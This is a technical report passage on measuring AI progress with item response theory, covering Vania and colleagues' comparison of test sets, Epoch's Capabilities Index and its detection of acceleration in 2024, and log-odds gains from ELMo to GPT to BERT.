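The method can compare systems that never took the same test, provided other systems link them. Suppose systems A and B score 60% and 80% on an easy test, and systems B and C score 30% and 55% on a harder one. If the items within each test are equally difficult, B is 0.98 units above A and C is 1.05 units above B, so C is about 2.03 units above A. The model predicts that A would score about 14% on the harder test. Only the differences have meaning, since adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged.

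Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, applied a fuller version to 29 English language tests:

probability = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−a(ability − difficulty)))

Here g is the chance that a very weak system guesses the item right, and a is how sharply the item separates stronger systems from weaker ones. Vania and colleagues fitted the model to the answers of 18 pretrained Transformers, each at five stages of fine-tuning. They then calculated how steep each item's curve was at the best system's ability. Where the curve is steep, a slightly better system would be noticeably more likely to get the item right.

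SNLI and MultiNLI had little steepness left, so even a real improvement in ability would barely have raised their scores. HellaSwag, a harder successor to SWAG, was among the tests with the most steepness left. Across the 22 tests with a human score, the gap to human performance correlated only weakly with the remaining steepness (0.21), which is another reason for caution with measures based on that gap.

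When Vania and colleagues refitted the model without the systems stronger than BERT, the steepness estimates hardly changed (the correlation was 0.955), so a researcher with only BERT and weaker networks could have compared the tests with similar results. But the study included only pretrained Transformers, not ELMo or earlier networks, so it can't show how far BERT was ahead of what came before.

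### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now uses the same idea to ask whether progress is speeding up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind Epoch's Capabilities Index. The method fits the S-shaped curve to whole benchmark scores instead of single questions, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It gives each model one number for capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. To fix the scale, the paper sets the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark to 0 and its slope to 1. The published index uses different units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026).

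The fitting procedure uses no dates, so a steady trend isn't built into the results. Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for a change of pace among the best models and found one in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is 1.95 times as fast, just short of the doubling they had chosen as their threshold. When they ran the detector on artificial data with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. If an acceleration seemed as likely as not beforehand, an alarm would raise its probability to only 72%, even if the detector never missed a real one (the author's calculation). Ho, Denain and colleagues cite independent support from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. METR had found signs that the doubling time of that length fell from seven months to four during 2024.

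A faster pace is not a jump in the sense used here, which requires one result well ahead of the trend. The index can help to find those as well. In the paper's list of notable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 in June 2024 and o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, scores 2.16 that September. At the earlier rate, the gain of 0.35 is worth a year of progress, so o1-mini came about nine months early. At the later rate it came only about three months early. (These are the author's estimates, and an unlisted model may have held the record in between.)

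*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) observes that Epoch's index isn't tied to any quantity with a meaning outside the tests, whereas METR's measure is expressed in human working time. Gwern saw a similar problem in perplexity. However, Epoch's approach can combine many more benchmarks. *Messier* (2026), a collection of test results for AI agents, provides a partial check on the index. A Rasch model fitted to its data ranks 74 models in much the same order as Epoch does, but this doesn't check the distances between models, which are needed to identify a jump.

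Epoch's scale doesn't usefully cover 2013–2019. Its 38 benchmarks include SuperGLUE but not GLUE, SNLI, MultiNLI, SQuAD or SWAG, because Epoch prioritizes tests that current models haven't saturated. Ho, Denain and colleagues also exclude any model with scores on fewer than four of the benchmarks. A typical network from 2015, built for a single task, can't meet that condition, so little links the earlier years to the later ones.

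ELMo systems, GPT and BERT all have accuracies on the same five tests, so their 2018 results can be placed on a small common scale. The table gives each step as a gain in log-odds, which equals the gain in Rasch ability if all the items in a test are equally difficult and guessing has no effect. The gains were calculated for this report from scores in the BERT paper.

| Test | ELMo system to GPT | GPT to BERT-large |
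|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| SST-2 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| QNLI | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| RTE | −0.03 | 0.61 |
| SWAG | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.54 |

On average, BERT's step is 1.4 times as large as GPT's. BERT's gains are also much more even, ranging from 0.35 to 0.61 across the five tests, while GPT's range from slightly below zero to 0.89. GPT's step equals BERT's on MultiNLI, is about 1.5 times as large on SWAG and is close to zero on RTE. If all five tests measured one underlying ability, the ratio between the two steps would be the same on each, even if some tests had steeper curves than others. A single ability score for 2018 would therefore depend heavily on which tests it included.
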